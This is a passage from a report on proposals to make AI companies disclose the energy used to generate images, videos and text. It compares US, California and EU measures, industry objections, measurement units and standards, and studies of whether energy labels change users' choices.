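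The 25-megawatt threshold could exclude a large video service such as HeyGen, which runs on more than 5,000 GPUs. If they were all H100s in eight-chip servers, they would draw about 6.4 megawatts at full power, or less than 10 megawatts including cooling.

Senator Edward Markey's bill has changed more over time. The 2024 version, S. 3732, called for a government study, a consortium to develop measurements and a voluntary reporting system, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *S. 3732*. Augusta Free Press said the reporting system was for organisations that develop or operate AI. That version lapsed when that Congress ended.

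Markey introduced a new version, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, on June 9 as S. 4727. Reporting would now be mandatory, with penalties, but the duty would fall on operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts, whereas the earlier version focused on AI developers. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act* (2026) lists four Democratic co-sponsors, no Republicans and no action beyond the introduction.

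S. 4727 would require the Environmental Protection Agency to write guidelines on calculating several measures, including "carbon intensity per task", which is close to a per-output figure. The bill doesn't define a task, and an operator that rents out its machines may not know what its tenants run on them. Carbon is also a poor substitute for energy when comparing models. Generating the default WAN2.1 clip uses 79 Wh, which would produce 32 grams of carbon dioxide on the average American grid and 8 grams on a grid that emits 100 grams per kilowatt-hour.

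A regulator could also act without a new bill. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged the Energy Information Administration to require yearly reports from data centres and other large electricity users, according to *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Warren's office. The response to the agency's earlier voluntary survey helps explain why the senators want a duty. Only one of 20 private data centres responded to a 2021 pilot, according to Compute Law Blog's *Energy and water use reporting for AI data centers*. The agency tried again in 2026 with three larger voluntary pilots and plans a mandatory national survey.

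### How California's bill lost its model figures

California came closer to requiring published figures for individual models. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 222 would originally have required developers to publish the energy used to build any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In May 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 222* (2025) proposed adding the energy used to run the model. From 2027, developers would have had to publish a yearly total in megawatt-hours, with the share generated in California.

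AB 222 did not require disclosure of the energy used per output or the number of outputs, so readers could not have calculated the average energy per video clip from the total energy used.

The threshold was also high. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, or about a month on 10,000 chips. Many image generators probably fall below the threshold, however many people use them.

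By July 7, the bill no longer required the model figures. It only required data-centre owners to give the state's utilities regulator their PUE and the regulator to study who pays for new grid costs, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 222* (2025). In August, the bill went to the Senate's suspense file, where appropriations committees often quietly stop legislation, as CalMatters (2025) explains. The committee held it there on August 29, according to LegiScan's *CA AB222* (2025).

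Technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of the year. That sum covers all their lobbying, so it doesn't show how much they spent on AB 222. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) describes the defeat of the data-centre energy bills as one of their biggest wins.

Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 1577, became law on September 21, 2026. It will require data centres to report their location, size, PUE and the fuel they burn on site, according to CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026). The state will publish only anonymised totals, and officials may not reveal the energy use of a data centre's customers. Those customers include AI developers that rent computing, so the law keeps confidential the information that AB 222 would have made public.

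### What Ebert and colleagues propose

Ebert and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for public disclosure. They want to extend the AI Act to inference by amending Article 53 and Annexes XI and XII, so that developers must publish how much energy and water their models use when answering users. At present this information goes to the authorities, if anyone collects it.

The paper considers two options for disclosing the total. The first is operating data: the number of queries per day or reporting period, the spread of energy per prompt, and the share of answers that come from a cache. The second is yearly totals for the energy, carbon and water of a whole service, such as Claude or Gemini. The yearly totals are easier to compare, but outsiders can't check them without the operating data, so the paper recommends requiring both.

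Anyone can calculate the mean from a yearly total and the number of queries. The paper also proposes disclosing the median, the mode (the most common value) and the standard deviation, which measures how far values spread around the mean. In the earlier example of nine clips at 10 Wh and one at 410 Wh, the standard deviation is 120 Wh. This shows that the clips differ widely, but not how many use a lot of energy. A figure for the most energy-intensive tenth would show that directly.

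The cache ratio affects the mean energy per answer because a service can resend a stored answer for almost no energy. If a new answer takes 0.30 Wh and 40% of answers come from the cache, the mean is about 0.18 Wh, even though the model is no more efficient. Caching matters less for image and video services, whose users usually expect a new image or video each time.

Developers would also disclose where they process requests from each part of the world, at least by cloud region, and whether the electricity comes from the grid or from a private source. Readers could then convert the energy figures into carbon emissions.

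The paper proposes that the EU's AI Office audit the figures and that approved researchers get access to the data under rules modelled on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Consumer organisations could also request the data and take action against companies that refuse. Regulators would require developers to submit their models for independent benchmarking, with the results published.

### A label where people use the model

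The most demanding duty in the paper would require developers to show a star rating for energy use on their home page and again when a user registers or chooses a model. The EU would introduce this through the Consumer Rights Directive. A 2024 amendment already requires sellers to show a repairability score for some products, and an energy score for digital services could be added to the same article. Changes to the Data Act or the Digital Services Act would require cloud companies that sell access to models to show the score to business customers too. Sites that host open models would add standardised information on energy use where it is available.

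Ebert and colleagues recommend building the label on the AI Energy Score, a project that two of the paper's four authors, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni, have led. The paper discusses the project openly, and the recommendation may still be right, but lawmakers should compare the Score with other methods before writing one into law. The Score still has no video task and tests only one request at a time.

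The paper mentions images and video in one proposal, a right to use a "green model". Users could tell a service to always choose the model with the best energy score among those that produce the required kind of output. The current star ratings would often not identify a single best model, because more than half of the image models have five stars. The definition also doesn't include quality, so the greenest model might produce images too poor to use.

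Services would also have to keep reasoning off by default and display a visible warning about the extra energy it uses. The paper doesn't propose a similar default for video resolution, although generating a WAN2.1 clip at 480p instead of 720p would cut its energy use by more than three-quarters.

| Proposal | What it covers | Energy per output? | Public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN initiative | AI companies' systems | No | Yes | Voluntary |
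| Sample contract clause | Models a customer buys | Energy or carbon per query, if there is no score | No | Available to buyers |
| S. 4213 (Durbin) | Data centres of 25 MW or more | No | Regional totals | In committee in August 2026 |
| S. 4727 (Markey) | AI data centres above 50 MW | Carbon "per task" | Yes, with exemptions | Introduced in June 2026 |
| AB 222, with the May 2025 amendments | Models above 10²⁵ operations | No, yearly totals | Yes | Model figures dropped; bill held in August 2025 |
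| AB 1577 | Data centres | No | Anonymised totals | Law since September 2026 |
| Ebert and colleagues | Models and services | Yes | Yes | Academic proposal |

### Trade secrets

The Los Angeles County Business Federation told California's legislators that AB 222 would expose "highly sensitive operational data that could reveal proprietary business information". A coalition that included TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that competitors could use energy data "to deduce trade secrets and inform competitive strategies".

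The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was unconvinced by the trade secret objection. Under California law, a trade secret must have economic value because others don't know it. The committee noted that Google had disclosed the energy used to train its language models in 2022 and 2023 without any apparent harm, and that DeepSeek had gained from showing how little computing it needed. The committee was not neutral, since Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, was also its chair. Both examples also concern training, and energy figures for a live service could reveal different information.

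Ebert and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to work out a company's set-up from aggregate consumption data. Energy use depends on the model's design, number format, batch size, cooling and other factors, and many combinations of these give the same total. The argument is convincing for a yearly average over all of a service's outputs.

An energy figure for a particular output could help a competitor estimate how many chips produced it. If a company states that an eight-second clip takes 40 Wh of GPU energy, and users receive it after 30 seconds, the average power was 4,800 W, about what seven H100s draw. The estimate would be wrong if the clip waited in a queue or shared its chips with other jobs, but a competitor could repeat the test at quiet hours.

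Energy figures for text could give competitors a similar clue. CLEER, the method Gamazaychikov and Luccioni's group released after the paper, uses a model's speed to estimate a range of possible energy use. It gives a range partly because the batch size is unknown. If the developer published the true energy use, a competitor could run the method in reverse and rule out many batch sizes.

Published energy figures could also reveal costs. A customer who paid $1.50 for a clip and learned that it took 25 Wh, corresponding to about 7 cents of chip time, would know there was room to negotiate. Companies have more reason to worry about this than about anyone copying their software, because a competitor can't work out how to train an equally good model from the number of chips or the batch size.

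The figures buyers most need, those for a fixed length and resolution, reveal more to competitors than a yearly average does. But competitors can already time the service at different settings, so publishing these figures would probably reveal little more. Daily query counts are also commercially sensitive, although Google and xAI have announced how many videos their users had made when the totals were impressive. Publishing the counts once a year would reveal less about short-term changes in demand.

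The bills protect confidential information through exemptions. S. 4727 would withhold information covered by the trade-secret exemption in freedom of information law, and AB 1577 lets operators identify data that they believe the law protects. New Jersey's governor vetoed an energy and water reporting bill and recommended anonymising the data, according to Compute Law Blog. Grid planners can still use anonymised data, but an energy label has to name the model to help someone choose between two video models.

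### Security

The Data Center Coalition (an industry association) and its allies argued that reporting could make data centres easier targets for hackers and industrial spies and open them to "potential exploitation by foreign adversaries". They said Virginia had dropped a similar bill over national security concerns.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the Virginia bill's author had withdrawn it, but found no evidence in the legislature's archive that security was the reason. California already shows the energy use of large buildings on a public map, including 59 data centres in 2023, and no major security problem has been reported. The security objection has some merit against publishing exact sites and monthly loads, but almost none against publishing the energy used per image, which doesn't reveal where any machine is.

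### Cost and competitiveness

TechNet's coalition said that AB 222 would create "unnecessary burdens" while "failing to deliver tangible benefits to the state". It also argued that the energy used for AI is hard to separate out because data centres support so many other services. This objection is fair for the owner of a shared building but weaker for a developer that controls its own service, because Google has separated Gemini's energy use across its own data centres.

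The cost to a small developer depends on what it has to measure. Generating the 350 clips in the seven-model study's procedure with WAN2.1-14B, the slowest model, would take one H100 about 182 hours, which costs about $365 at $2 an hour. Generating the AI Energy Score's 10,000 outputs with the same model would cost over $10,000. Staff time is extra in both cases, but almost anyone who can train a video model can afford a small laboratory test.

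Measuring a live service is harder, especially for a small company that rents its chips and has no electricity meter. Ebert and colleagues concede that companies may find the detailed operating data "onerous and commercially sensitive", but their proposal sets no minimum size for services that would have to report it. AB 222 exempted small developers by covering only models with very large training runs, and the committee's amendment also exempted third parties that run someone else's open model. For image and video services, a threshold based on yearly electricity use would make more sense, because a popular service can use a lot of electricity even if its model took little computing to train.

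Opponents also warn that companies will go elsewhere. TechNet's coalition said the bill "risks stifling job creation and innovation by discouraging data center expansion". Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed a separate bill on data centres' water use in 2025, saying he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without knowing the full impact on businesses and consumers (Mayer Brown, 2025). In September 2026, industry groups objected that a new package of bills unfairly singled out data centres (Miller, 2026, *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor*).

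A rule for buildings could influence where a company builds, but a rule for models is harder to escape by moving. AB 222 would have applied before a developer used a model commercially or offered it to others, wherever the chips were. The developer could still delay or withhold a product to avoid publishing the number, but it would give up sales in the state.

### Premature standards

Regulators could wait until everyone agrees on how to measure energy use. The argument for waiting is that a law can lock in a bad method. If a legislature had adopted the AI Energy Score's text test as a measure of live services, companies would have had to publish a figure for Llama 3.1 70B about 40 times the one on the ML.ENERGY leaderboard. Developers would also have had little reason to improve batching, because it wouldn't have led to better results on the test.

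Ebert and colleagues reply that without a standard, developers can "cherry-pick favorable measurements" and make comparison impossible. They want European standards bodies to turn an existing benchmark into a technical standard, a process that would leave time to correct the benchmark's faults.

The American bills differ on whether standards should come before reporting. S. 4727 would have a consortium identify the standards needed, and the Environmental Protection Agency would consult it before writing the reporting rules. The bill gives the agency a year for its study but sets no deadline for the rules, so the first reports could be years away. The AB 222 amendments changed "calculate" to "estimate", which would have let developers publish sooner but with any method they chose.

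An early duty to publish an estimate and its method seems better than either. The first figures would be hard to compare, but critics could find their weaknesses, as they did with Google's figures. A star rating should come later, because it hides those weaknesses from the people who rely on it.

### Per-output figures and total consumption

A falling figure per output can distract from rising total consumption, as Ebert and colleagues illustrate with Google Search. Google reported 0.3 Wh per search in 2009, when people made about 792 billion searches a year. By 2025 they made about 5 trillion. If each used as much energy as a median Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh, the energy per search would have fallen by 20% while the total rose about fivefold.

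The total would still have risen fivefold, from about 238 to 1,200 gigawatt-hours. The paper gives a sixfold increase, but that is the growth in the number of searches. The example is hypothetical, because many searches don't use Gemini.

Many supporters of the American bills care mainly about totals and particular places. In a statement released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen complained that developers "lock all the detail behind non-disclosures". A town deciding on a planned data centre needs to know how much electricity and water the centre would use and how much noise it would make. The energy used per clip wouldn't help, which may be one reason the bills that have advanced furthest deal with buildings.

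The objection is a good argument against publishing a per-output figure alone, especially as a star rating, but not against publishing it with total energy use. Without the number of outputs, a total can't show whether a service's energy use grew because more people used the service or because each clip took more energy.

### Flattering figures and bad estimates

Companies may use disclosure as advertising. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University report that inspired Guterres's initiative, presented it to companies as a "golden chance to change some of the wrong perceptions" about AI, according to UN University. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the lowest figures have the most reason to take part. Even under a mandatory scheme, a company could present a short, low-resolution clip as its typical output.

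Independent benchmarks would prevent the second trick, but they would not measure the live service. Disclosing the live service's total yearly energy use and number of outputs would help, because readers could then calculate the mean energy per output, which could be higher than a published median. Auditors would still have to check that the total was complete.

Without company data, legislators and researchers use less reliable numbers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the claim that a ChatGPT query takes ten times as much energy as a Google search. It also cited an estimate of 140 Wh for generating a 100-word email, about 450 times Microsoft's later estimate for a longer answer.

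Ebert and colleagues use an estimate of 18 Wh per GPT-5 request to suggest that ChatGPT could consume as much electricity as over a million American homes, though they acknowledge relying on third-party figures. At 2.5 billion requests a day, 18 Wh per request would equal the electricity use of about 1.6 million homes. Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh would bring that down to about 30,000 homes.

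## What would a standard disclosure have to state?

Two teams that apply a good measurement standard to the same system should get comparable results without consulting each other. The Green Software Foundation, in its *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025), set this goal for its method of calculating AI's carbon emissions. A law that only required companies to publish their "energy per clip" would fall far short of this goal, because each company could choose the clip length, the traffic level and which equipment to count.

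### Per clip, per second or per megapixel

Energy per clip is the easiest unit to understand, but clips differ in length and size. Dividing by seconds or pixels can adjust for this, but the three units give three different rankings for three of the models that Delavande and colleagues tested. The last column divides the energy by the total number of pixels in all the frames, in millions.

| Model | Clip | Wh per clip | Wh per second | Wh per megapixel |
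|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-1.3B | 1280×720, 81 frames, 5.4 s | 90.5 | 16.8 | 1.21 |
| Mochi 1 | 848×480, 84 frames, 2.8 s | 52.1 | 18.6 | 1.52 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 720×480, 49 frames, 6.1 s | 25.3 | 4.1 | 1.49 |

Mochi 1 overtakes WAN2.1 in the per-second column because its clip plays at 30 frames a second, which makes it short. Playback speed doesn't affect the energy the model uses. WAN2.1's 81 frames last 5.4 seconds at 15 frames a second and 10.1 seconds at eight, so a developer could nearly halve its reported energy per second just by slowing the clip down.

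A per-second figure also misleads because energy can grow faster than the length of the clip. The WAN2.1 formula gives these values for GPU energy at 1280 by 720 pixels and 15 frames a second:

| Clip | Wh per clip | Wh per second |
|---|---|---|
| 41 frames, 2.7 s | 25 | 9 |
| 81 frames, 5.4 s | 79 | 15 |
| 161 frames, 10.7 s | 274 | 26 |

A buyer who scaled up the figure for the shortest clip would expect the longest to use about 100 Wh, but the formula gives 274 Wh. A per-second unit works better for a service that builds long videos from fixed-length pieces, because each piece adds about the same amount of energy.

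The Green Software Foundation's specification, Software Carbon Intensity for AI (SCI for AI), expresses emissions per image for image generators and per second for video generators. The summary in the foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives no clip length, frame rate or resolution for these units.

Energy per megapixel has a similar weakness because it changes with resolution. In tests by Iyengar and colleagues, the image model Qwen-Image used 4.3 Wh per megapixel for a 512 by 512 image and 3.4 Wh per megapixel for a 1024 by 1024 one, so larger images look more efficient. For the video model WAN2.1, the figure roughly doubled when resolution rose from 832 by 480 to 1280 by 720 pixels, so higher-resolution video looks less efficient.

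Counting energy per output that the user keeps would be closer to what people care about. If one model takes 20 attempts at 50 Wh to produce a usable clip and another takes three attempts at 200 Wh, the second uses less energy (600 Wh against 1,000). An article from the Green Software Foundation similarly argues for measuring completed tasks instead of outputs. But the result depends on how demanding users are, and a service can see which clips people download but not which ones they use. The number of clips generated per download is useful extra information, but it is too easy to distort to be the main unit.

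The best choice is therefore to state the energy used per image or clip at several specified sizes. For video, measuring three clip lengths at one resolution would be enough to show a buyer how steeply a model's energy use rises with length.

### The reference task

Each type of output needs its own reference task, a fixed specification that testers use to compare models. Ebert and colleagues report that the ratio between the highest and lowest energy use on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, which covers ten tasks, grew from about 62,000 in February 2025 to about 343,000 in December. A single scale for all tasks would make almost all image generators look the same.

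Testing every model at its default settings would let a developer lower its reported energy use by making the default clip smaller. Testing all models at the same settings prevents this but hides the energy saved by models trained to finish in a few steps, as probably happened in the AI Energy Score's image test.

A better rule would specify the clip's length, resolution and frame rate, and whether it has sound. The developer would then choose the number of generation steps and the software, provided that the version it measures is the one customers get.

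Under that rule, a developer could cut steps until picture quality dropped. A minimum quality score would limit this, but publishing the test outputs is a simpler safeguard. Delavande and colleagues released all the videos they generated, so anyone can compare the clip that took 415 Wh with the one that took 3.7 Wh.

Most of the Sora videos that Coignion and colleagues collected were five seconds long at 480p, so a clip with those settings would be a realistic reference for casual use. A second reference clip, perhaps ten seconds at 1080p, would suit professional work. For images, 1024 by 1024 pixels is a common size. The disclosure should also give the resolution of the model's original output, because some services generate a small picture and enlarge it.

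For text, the standard also has to fix the questions, but not the length of the answers.

### What to count

The AI Energy Score counts only the GPU, which makes the test easy to repeat but leaves out the processor, memory, network and storage. The Green Software Foundation estimates that these can add 30% or more. In the WAN2.1 test, the processor and memory alone added 15%.

SCI for AI sets a wider boundary and counts all the hardware reserved for a system, so spare machines raise the score. It also adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware, although the Green Software Foundation admits that manufacturers rarely publish the necessary data.

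A benchmark should cover the energy used by at least the whole computer, while a figure for a service should cover all the data-centre energy needed to run it, including energy used by idle machines, rejected outputs and the models that rewrite prompts. If companies list these parts separately, as Google did for Gemini, readers can compare two services even when one total includes more parts than the other. Companies should also report training energy separately, because the share assigned to each output depends on how many outputs the model eventually produces.

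The energy used by shared equipment is harder to divide. The Green Software Foundation describes an organisation that ran its software on someone else's hardware and knew how much data passed through the system, but not how much power the machines drew. In the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), experts from several standards bodies say that companies should include shared infrastructure even when they can't divide it precisely, and document their assumptions and the uncertainty. This is stricter than the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice.

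A standard also has to settle whether the main figure is energy or carbon. The SCI formula is:

carbon per unit = (energy × carbon intensity of the grid + share of hardware emissions) ÷ number of units

A 5.4-second WAN2.1 clip that uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours would cause 3 grams of emissions in Sweden and 71 in Poland, assuming 1 gram for the hardware and the Green Software Foundation's approximate values of 20 grams per kilowatt-hour for Sweden and 700 for Poland. The same model on the same chip would therefore score about 0.6 grams per second of video in Sweden and 13 in Poland.

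The difference comes entirely from the grid, and the foundation acknowledges that energy is easier to verify and compare across countries. Companies should therefore publish watt-hours and the location of the data centre, so that readers can calculate the carbon emissions.

### The statistic and its uncertainty

For a benchmark, it hardly matters whether the tester publishes the mean or the median. WAN2.1's GPU energy, for example, varied by only about 0.1 Wh around its mean of 78.8 Wh. For a live service, the mean and median can be far apart, so the company should publish both, along with the number of outputs and the average for the most energy-intensive tenth of them.

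The 0.1 Wh spread in the WAN2.1 test leaves out differences between chips and any error in the estimated memory figure. A useful error range would include both, and the disclosure would state which parts the company measured and which it estimated.

### Load, version and date

The company should report latency with the number of chips used and the number of requests those chips were handling, and should separate generation time from queueing time. Batching matters far more for text than for video, so one load level is probably enough for a video benchmark, but a text benchmark should cover both a lightly loaded and a busy server.

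The disclosure has to name the exact model version, the number format and the date of measurement. Naming only "Veo" is too vague because, by one estimate, Veo 3.1 uses 28% more energy per clip than Veo 3.

Developers could publish new benchmark figures for every version of an image or video model, because retesting takes little time. Two warm-up runs and five measured runs of a single prompt take about 48 minutes for WAN2.1-1.3B and under four hours for the 14B version.

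Service figures need to cover a longer period that includes quiet nights and busy days. Yearly publication is cheaper, but it could leave a figure badly out of date if energy use changes as fast as Google reports for Gemini. Quarterly publication would be a reasonable compromise, with an earlier update after any major change. Old figures should stay online so that readers can follow the trend.

### A worked disclosure

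The published data on WAN2.1-1.3B are enough to fill in most of a standard disclosure. The right-hand column shows what a customer would typically know after making a similar clip on a commercial service.

| Item | WAN2.1-1.3B in the laboratory | Known to a commercial customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Public version on Hugging Face, tested in 2025 | Usually the name, not always the version |
| Output | 1280×720, 81 frames at 15 frames a second (5.4 s), no sound | Yes, but not whether a second model enlarged it |
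| Denoising | 50 steps, two runs of the network per step | No |
| Hardware | One H100 and an eight-core processor | No |
| Load | One request at a time, nothing else running | No |
| Time | 410 s | Yes, but including any queue |
| GPU energy | 78.8 Wh | No |
| Processor energy | 7.4 Wh | No |
| Memory energy (estimated) | 4.3 Wh | No |
| Total for these parts | 90.5 Wh | No |
| With an assumed PUE of 1.1 | About 100 Wh | No |
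| Statistic | Mean of five runs for each of 50 prompts | No |

The last energy figure still leaves out the server's fans, its power supply losses and the network equipment. With the same PUE and Coignion and colleagues' factors for the equipment around the GPU, the clip would use about 150 Wh. A standard that only told companies to "include PUE" would allow either figure.

Even if a commercial service published every line of this table for its own model, its customers would not know how much energy their clips used. They would also need to know whether the service made extra versions, how many clips it rejected or lost in crashes, and how much energy went to spare machines and prompt rewriting, none of which is measured by a test of one clip on one chip.

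### A benchmark figure and a service figure

A standard could therefore require two figures. The benchmark figure would give the energy a model needs for the reference task on known hardware, and the service figure would give the electricity the company used per output delivered to users.

If the law required only the benchmark, companies would get no credit for switching off idle machines or rejecting fewer clips. If it required only the service figure, a company could look efficient because its customers happened to order short, low-resolution clips. With both, the two figures may still point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

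| Wh per clip | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, reference clip | 40 | 60 |
| Live service, clips of the same size | 70 | 30 |
| Live service, all clips | 90 | 45 |

A's model uses less energy than B's in the laboratory, but B's service uses half as much energy per clip as A's. With only the top and bottom rows, a reader could not tell whether A runs its service inefficiently or has customers who order longer clips. The middle row, the live average for clips that match the reference task, shows that both are true. A uses 30 Wh more than its benchmark for a clip of the same size, and its customers' choices add another 20 Wh.

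Which row to use depends on the decision. B is the better choice for someone making a standard clip on one of the two services. A company planning to run one of the models on its own machines should start from the benchmark, where A does better. Only the bottom row, multiplied by the number of clips, is useful for estimating total electricity demand.

B's service uses half the energy that its benchmark test showed, perhaps because customers get a faster version of the model than the one B submitted. A regulator could require an explanation whenever the top two rows differ by more than a set factor, such as two.

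The middle row is the most demanding because the company has to assign energy to individual clips. This is fairly easy for video, since one clip usually occupies whole chips and the company can add up the chip time. For text, hundreds of requests share a chip, so the company would have to use a rule to divide the energy among them, for example in proportion to the number of tokens.

Some existing proposals also have two parts, but divide the figures differently. The Coalition for Sustainable AI recommends yearly totals for company reports and figures per unit of work for users. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes one score for building a model and another for using it. Neither scheme requires a laboratory figure alongside one from a live service. The parent SCI specification allows a company to model a typical use and measure it in a laboratory, according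 to release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci*. Two companies could therefore publish scores in the same unit, one measured in a laboratory and the other in a live service.

### What standards bodies have done

Article 40 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to ask the European standards bodies for standards on energy. For high-risk systems, the request must cover energy use over the whole life cycle. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only "energy-efficient development", so a standard that followed this wording could leave out the energy used to generate images and videos.

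The Commission announced in October 2025 that it would soon adopt a request on reporting the energy use of AI systems and general-purpose models, according to Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator. It is unclear whether the Commission has since done so.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies working on AI, have so far published a technical report, *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). It describes ways to estimate AI's carbon footprint and is meant to support later standards. Their planned standard, prEN 18287, is more relevant because it should contain metrics for the environmental impact of AI systems and services.

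At the global level, ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) gives an overview that includes "potential metrics". It too is a technical report, so it informs companies without setting requirements. *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, adapts life-cycle assessment to AI. Its chapter headings cover types of AI system, comparisons between systems and indirect effects, but not test tasks for images or video.

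France's standards body, AFNOR, had already published a specification in June 2024 on "frugal AI", meaning AI that uses as few resources as possible. Arcep suggests using this specification as a basis for the European work, partly because it supports quantitative assessment over the whole life cycle.

| Body | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC | Technical report TR 18145 | Published February 2025 |
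| CEN-CENELEC | Standard prEN 18287 | In development in February 2026, planned for 2026 |
| ISO/IEC | Technical report TR 20226 | Published July 2025 |
| ITU | Recommendation L.1801 | Published February 2026 |
| ITU | Guidance on scoring AI systems | Planned for 2027 |
| IEEE (engineers' association) | Standard P7100 on measuring AI's environmental impact | In development in February 2026, planned for 2026 |
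| AFNOR | SPEC 2314 on frugal AI | Published June 2024 |
| Green Software Foundation | SCI for AI | Ratified; submission to ISO planned for spring 2026 |

The planned dates come mostly from the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which warns that they are very uncertain. The date for SCI for AI is from the Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*. Of the finished documents, the foundation's specification is the most specific about images and video, but companies calculate their own scores and nobody has to verify them.

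None of the published documents appears to define a reference task for generating images or video. SCI for AI defines units, but a standard disclosure also needs a reference task. The coalition mentions reporting per "specific size of image", but its example is a classifier, which recognises images instead of generating them. The AI Energy Score comes closest in practice, with 1,000 fixed prompts for images but nothing for video. CEN-CENELEC and IEEE could still add such tasks to their drafts.

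The Commission's study may not fill this gap either. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) lists the data that are necessary according to the study, including the number of operations, number format, power draw, load, hardware, location, data-centre overhead and measurement method. These would fill in most of the WAN2.1 table, but the list does not include output length or resolution.

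## Would published figures change what people and companies do?

Published energy figures would probably change some choices, mainly where people can easily switch to another model and lose little. In experiments with chatbots, the effect of energy information has ranged from no clear change to an eightfold rise in the share of people choosing the efficient model. Few of these studies included images, none tested video, and none seems to have used a figure that a developer measured on its own service.

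Published figures could influence individual users, business and public buyers, or developers. Users could choose a smaller model, a lower resolution or fewer attempts, but only if they see the figure when choosing. Buyers could compare suppliers before signing a contract that covers thousands of employees. Developers might compete to lower their figures even if few users read them. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* also suggests that data centre operators could pass on their electricity savings to developers of efficient models.

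### What people say they would do

In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned.

In *Reducing the Costs and Environmental Impacts of AI*, Jane Elizabeth Miller (2025) presented a nationally representative survey of 3,043 Americans to the National Academies. Of those surveyed, 88% had used generative AI in the past month. Miller concluded that many people know little about its energy use and that simple disclosures could help casual users pick a more suitable model, write prompts that need fewer tokens or use AI when data centres are less busy. She asked respondents how likely they were to change their habits, but did not observe whether they did.

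Support for saving energy falls when people have to give something up. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people, most of them in research or technology jobs. An energy-efficient chatbot mode appealed to 69%, but only 39% would choose an efficient model if it performed worse. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* reports the results of a study in which people chose between AI assistants with different features and prices.

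A general warning about energy can also reduce people's stated interest in AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of their 2,142 American participants a text comparing AI's energy use with that of whole countries. This group's stated future use of AI was 9.3 points lower on the survey's scale than that of participants who saw no text, but their willingness to buy a premium subscription did not clearly change. The text gave no figures for individual models, so the result doesn't show whether people would switch between them.

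### What people chose in experiments

The largest effect comes from *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, an experiment in which 365 British participants chose between two fictional chatbot models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. About half also saw an energy label like the EU's, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B. Of those who saw the label, 39.3% chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% of those who didn't.

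This is strong evidence that a label can influence a choice, but the size of the effect probably won't carry over to real services. Without the label, participants had almost no reason to pick the model with fewer stars. The study also used a single, low-stakes task, and most people who saw the label still chose the model rated F.

The label may also have made the efficient model seem worse. Both options secretly ran on GPT-4o mini, yet people who chose the "efficient" one were less satisfied (median 5.33 versus 6.00) and rated its quality lower. The researchers call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If the effect is real, it gives developers a reason not to label their services this way.

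The closest evidence for images comes from *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*, by Starke, Dauth and colleagues. Each of 93 participants made nine choices between mock-up options that differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. Three of the choices involved generating an image. One group also saw a picture of a living, drooping or dead plant under each option. This group chose low-impact options 23.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% in the other group.

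Both groups could read each option's environmental impact, so the six-point difference measures the effect of the plant pictures, not of disclosure. People who saw the plants accepted low quality about twice as often (15.1% against 7.8%) but were no more willing to wait. For image generation, the most popular combination was high quality with a moderate wait of two minutes. The study described quality in words, so participants did not see how the quality levels differed.

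Patkar's team also tested energy information in everyday use. For five days, 11 people used a chatbot that estimated the energy of each answer and let them switch between three models. They sent 56% of their 278 prompts to the smallest model. The team estimates that answering all the prompts used 165 Wh, 47% less than the 309 Wh the largest model would have used.

That saving is uncertain because the study had no control group, and participants might have chosen a smaller model for some prompts even without energy information. The calculation also assumes that the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, uses about 2% as much energy per token as GPT-4o. The figure is about 25% for a 300-token answer in the estimates by Jegham and colleagues given earlier, which would make the saving smaller.

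People also kept the largest model for their heaviest work. It handled about a quarter of the prompts but accounted for 89% of the estimated energy. Prompts did not get shorter, so any saving came from switching models.

Other studies provide little or no evidence of a change in behaviour:

- In *Visualizing AI Energy Use* (2025), 168 undergraduates used versions of ChatGPT with energy cues ranging from footnotes to interactive meters. Their behaviour did not differ significantly between the versions, though some said the cues had made them think.
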